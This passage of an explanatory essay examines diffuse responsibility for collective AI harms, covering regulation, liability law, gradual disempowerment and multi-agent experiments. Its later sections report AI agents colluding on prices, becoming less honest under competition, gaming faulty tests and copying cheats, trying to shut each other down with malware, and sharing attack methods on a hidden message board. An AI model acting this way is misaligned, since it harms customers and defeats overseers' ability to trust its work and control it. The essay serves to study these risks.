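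Matheny counted bit operations, so his threshold is not simply ten times California's. If one calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his threshold equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, and a Claude model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ would have exceeded it. With 8-bit numbers, the threshold would be about 1.25 × 10²⁶, and the same model would have fallen below it.

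Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient.

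A lower limit would still apply to one training run at a time. The programs that took part in the 2010 flash crash would have fallen far below all of these thresholds, and many copies of a cheap model can interact as badly as a few expensive ones. Critch and Russell's broader suggestion, auditable reports on how companies use computing and communications, would be more relevant to Type 1, though much more intrusive.

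### Oversight across companies

The second problem is how to monitor the collective behaviour of algorithms around the world. Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to do this, and to judge whether people could still shut down or redirect what they call the "algorithmic economy". They leave open whether the information should go to the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body. As of December 2026, no institution appears to have this job.

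Financial regulators come closest to addressing this type of risk. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC ordered stock exchanges and brokers to build a consolidated audit trail, a shared record of orders for US shares and options. Investigators can use it to reconstruct how different firms' orders interacted, but it doesn't cover futures, where the crash began. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, has warned that markets could move together if many firms rely on similar AI models. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

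The Medicare case suggests how far other sectors are from this. The breach happened in June, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company learned of it only in August, while reviewing misaligned activity by its models. Coker reports that OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, and that the notice reached Australia's cyber security centre five days later. This case involved only one company's agent and one government's website. If a harm were spread across many companies' agents, each company might see only its own harmless-looking part.

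Australia ordered an urgent review of how it responds to such incidents. The review will also inform planned legislation on AI standards. In September 2026, Australia joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI development.

### The missing technical discipline

The third problem Critch and Russell raise is that an overseer would need a science for interpreting what it sees. They imagine a field that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. As a first step, they suggest simplified mathematical models of the settings in which algorithms operate, perhaps drawn in a language like UML, which software engineers use to diagram systems and the people who work with them.

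Parts of this field exist. Safety engineers use system-theoretic process analysis, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, to look for accidents in which every component works as designed. They draw the control loops between people, organisations and machines, and ask which commands would be dangerous if somebody gave them too early, too late or not at all. Central banks model how the failure of one bank spreads to others. Researchers also run experiments on groups of competing AI agents. None of this work has yet produced a standard test that a regulator could apply to agents from thousands of companies, partly because the agents and their uses change much faster than banks do.

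### Who pays when many parties contributed

If prevention fails, victims may sue. Where several parties are liable for the same damage, the law often makes them jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. Whoever pays must try to recover the others' shares. If three companies are liable for €900,000 and two are bankrupt, the third pays everything. Victims don't have to work out how much of the damage each party caused, but the rule applies only to parties that are already liable.

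The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to AI. Software developers and providers of AI systems now face the same strict liability as manufacturers of physical goods, so a victim need not prove carelessness (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts may presume this in some difficult cases. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes a "cascade" of liable businesses, in which the victim can, for example, claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

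The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which excluded that day, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". Products placed on the market earlier remain under the previous directive.

Strict liability can cover some harms even when everyone who contributed acted lawfully, because a company can legally sell a product that turns out to be defective. The directive's preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern production fairly (European Union, 2024). Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to the one in question. A company could therefore be liable if its purchasing agent malfunctioned whenever it interacted with a rival's agent, even if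 the agent worked perfectly alone.

The directive would still not cover the main Type 1 examples. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or discrimination. That excludes both the investors who lost money in the flash crash and the rejected job applicants in Story 1a. The applicants would also struggle to show that the algorithm was defective, because its predictions kept coming true.

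The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have helped victims by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. Because it required fault, it would have helped them little where everyone had acted lawfully and with reasonable care.

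Legislators can go further. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste sites even if their dumping was legal at the time, and a single company can be liable for the whole cost when the harm can't be divided. Investigators can test the soil at these sites and look for records of who used them. A similar law for AI would need records of which systems took part in a harm, and that would require a kind of oversight that does not yet exist.

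### Whom experts hold responsible

Liability law concerns who caused a past harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

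For nearly every risk, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. People affected by AI without necessarily using it scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, as did AI users. Companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data seemed the least vulnerable, usually scoring 2.

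These ratings are compatible with Type 1. The study defined responsibility as a combination of who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. A regulator can score highly on the first two without having created anything. "General-purpose AI developers" are also a group of rivals, and the experts did not say which of them should slow down first. The experts put the chance that competition would contribute to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if current practices continued, and at about 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may overestimate such dangers, and the study counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe.

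The experts agreed less about actors in the middle of the scale. One example from Saeri and colleagues is whether infrastructure providers should answer for risks from many interacting agents. They think more data would not settle this, because the answer depends on how much weight people give to distant causes compared with immediate ones. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many ends up with nobody, and recommend that developers and governments keep the primary responsibility while others add layers of protection. Competition makes that harder, because it puts developers who take precautions at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

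## Whether well-behaved AI systems can cause collective harm

Christiano's main objection to Critch's Production Web story was that the companies' software did not really serve its owners. By October 2024 Critch was also worried about a future in which such software did serve its owners. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, a post explaining his move into healthcare technology, he put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to people losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. The other 50 points came from a slower process he called industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He expected most of this second risk to arise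 between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying by 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources or war.

Critch treats the two figures as separate, so they imply that a world which kept control of its first AGI systems would still have about a 77% chance of extinction (50 out of 65). He had become much more pessimistic since 2021. His numbers are personal judgements, and the post explains why he is worried better than it explains why the numbers are so high.

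In a newer answer to Christiano, Critch argues that some owners won't mind if humanity dies out. He calls people "successionist" if they foresee machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes and accept it. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. He expects a similar share of all people to tolerate a fully automated economy and gain power from it until they die too, which could happen even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly throughout.

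This deals with the alignment objection, but it makes the story a worse example of diffuse responsibility. If a minority knowingly pushes the economy towards human extinction, TASRA's category of wilful indifference fits better than Type 1. It is also unclear why everyone else would let them. One commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the main difficulty might be getting them to agree that it was coming.

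Critch proposes protecting industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that profitable businesses have a reason to lobby for human survival. Another commenter asked how people could maintain that protection without economic, political or military power. Critch conceded that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power over the machines. He gave them about a 15% chance of doing so.

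### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of control that doesn't depend on anyone wanting it. Krueger, a co-author of ARCHES, also co-wrote this paper. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

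AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. Competition pushes companies to automate, as in the Production Web scenario, until wages are no longer most people's source of income. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once a government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated policing makes revolt harder. People might grow richer while losing their influence or, in a more severe outcome, machines might outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford to live.

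Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies could also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Culture could shift too, because people already have personal reasons to reduce the stigma of close relationships with AI, and each such change makes it easier to hand over more to AI.

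Kulveit and colleagues extend the Production Web mainly by explaining what happens to governments. Shulman had objected in 2021 that powerful states would stop companies from endangering everyone. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a state might lose both the motive and the ability to stop them, without companies having to defend their factories against an army.

Their historical evidence is weaker. They compare future governments to rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and often answer less to their citizens. But the rulers of oil states and the people who get rich there are human, so the comparison is much better evidence that most citizens could lose influence than that everybody could. Oil money also doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

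### Whether good advice would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, centrally objects that people will still own companies, land and shares even though wages may disappear. If machines earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners, and if machines do earn wages, governments can tax them. The reply argues that the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small number of people still firmly in control and truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies are also few enough to reach an agreement, and because they would interact repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it. Its guess is that a world with well-aligned AI in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

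In online debates about the paper, its defenders doubted that advice would change much. Chief executives and prime ministers already serve the institutions they lead, and those who stop pursuing profit or national power tend to be replaced. An AI adviser might also be more loyal to the institution than to the person asking. One defender imagined an AI that agrees the government needs drastic reform but offers mental health tips instead of help, because helping might be illegal.

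Another defender described a contest between two teams, each made up of people and an AI. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. Team A wins, but its people are no longer in charge. A critic answered that people can let a loyal AI make every decision and still own the proceeds, so Team B's condition might put it at very little disadvantage.

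The contest example also depends on a small lead winning everything. Under ordinary competition, a slightly slower company loses ground only gradually, as the 2021 argument about saving rates showed, but a slightly slower army might lose everything in a war. The defenders' case is therefore stronger for armies than for most industries.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the best case for the opposing view, and this may be the most convincing answer to its own point about advisers. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful assistants are available, but their users deploy less AI and gradually fall behind, while everyone else adopts beliefs that justify what they are doing. Most people choose not to hear the warning, so nobody has to suppress it. However,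 the systems in this scenario are already somewhat misaligned, so it doesn't show that aligned AI alone could cause a catastrophe.

The reply also argues that a slow danger leaves time to study it and respond, with AI helping. That is reassuring only if the people who notice the danger still have the power to act on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios on different grounds, noting that they all assume progress in AI will continue uninterrupted, as it has up to December 2026.

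### What an experiment would have to show

None of these arguments measures how strong the pressures are, but experiments on groups of AI agents can at least show whether such effects occur on a small scale. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

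*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a conflict among several Claude agents. Anthropic had put them to work on the same code and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. Anderson argues more generally that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each of its members has.

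Such failures can happen inside a single company, so they aren't enough to show that responsibility is diffuse. To support Type 1 in its strict form, an experiment would have to show that each system served its owner, that the harm persisted when the systems were replaced with others, and that nobody was mainly accountable. Replacing the systems matters because if the harm came from one model, its developer could fix it and would be the obvious party to blame.

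### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Collusion between pricing agents is the closest example of well-behaved AI systems causing collective harm. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) simulated a market with two sellers, each with a pricing agent built on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price at the same time, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was software.

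If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells this many units, which cost 1 each to make:

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

A seller that lowers its price wins customers from its rival. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. At that price, each seller earns about 34 per round. But if one seller cut its price to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92, it would earn about 41 and the rival about 20. High prices therefore last only if neither seller undercuts the other.

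The GPT-4 agents mostly kept prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. With instructions that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With instructions that only repeated the goal of profit, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated this second version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive price.

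Part of the reason was that the agents' plans favoured avoiding price wars. Of 239 sentences in the plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check that the plans affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged more. On average, agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices over several rounds, which is how human cartels discourage cheating.

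These agents mostly did what their owners wanted, at their customers' expense. It is also hard to say who was responsible. Each merchant could have bought the software in good faith, and might have asked it about collusion first. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not help. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, and the merchants made none. Prosecutors may not accept that excuse, though. In May 2026 a senior official at the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

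It is less clear whether the result holds for other agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested a similar market with four sellers, using cheap models from four companies in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices rose so far above the monopoly level that too many customers stopped buying.

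Customers seem to have paid more than the competitive price in all four markets, so changing the model did not remove the harm to them. The GPT agents, however, overcharged customers without earning their owners any extra profit. Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall than uniform ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee used small models with little or no reasoning, and stronger ones might behave differently.

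Lee's mixed markets also show how hard assigning blame could be. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. A court would have to decide whether to blame the seller that raised the price or the sellers that profited most.

Lee cites some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Higher petrol prices are harmful, but far from catastrophic. The pricing experiments support a mild form of Type 1, in which many people lose some money and no seller bears most of the blame.

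### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition makes AI less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who chose between pairs of drafts. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning drafts, and in some versions also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the resulting text for falsehoods and other harmful content.

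Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Most strikingly, false claims in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the trained model beat the original in about 57.5% of comparisons. Most changes were smaller. For example, the version of Llama trained on comments won about 56% of sales comparisons, and misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another, which makes those trade-offs look neater than they were.

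Two results don't fit the idea that the models succeeded by becoming less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often (from 0.9% to 1.4% with the simpler training method) but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, with false claims falling from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. The gain in persuasiveness seems real, since human participants who compared Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

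The experiment is weaker evidence for Type 1 than the pricing studies. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so a model that invented a product's material was disobeying its instructions. A real seller could have been prosecuted for deceptive advertising as a result, and would have been clearly accountable. The competition was also limited, because the training compared drafts from the same model and no rival company adapted in response. The study does show how a company could make its own model slightly less honest by rewarding whatever sells, without asking it to lie.

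### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the expected wrong answer.

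When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teams were also told that a submission only had to pass the visible tests to be accepted, which caused part of the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated.

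Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if nobody had already accepted the cheat. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do so. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

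Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

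These agents did not serve their owner, who had forbidden the cheat and received useless code. The result also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Responsibility was also clear, because whoever runs such a team chooses the model and the tests. The experiments are more useful as a warning about safety testing, because a developer who tested these agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

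Anderson describes a similar incident outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents set up a hidden message board where they shared attack methods, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. They had probably found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they corrupted one another. OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible because it ran all the agents and had switched off its monitoring for the test. Assigning responsibility would be much harder if the agents had belonged to many companies and had picked up the same habit from a website they all used.
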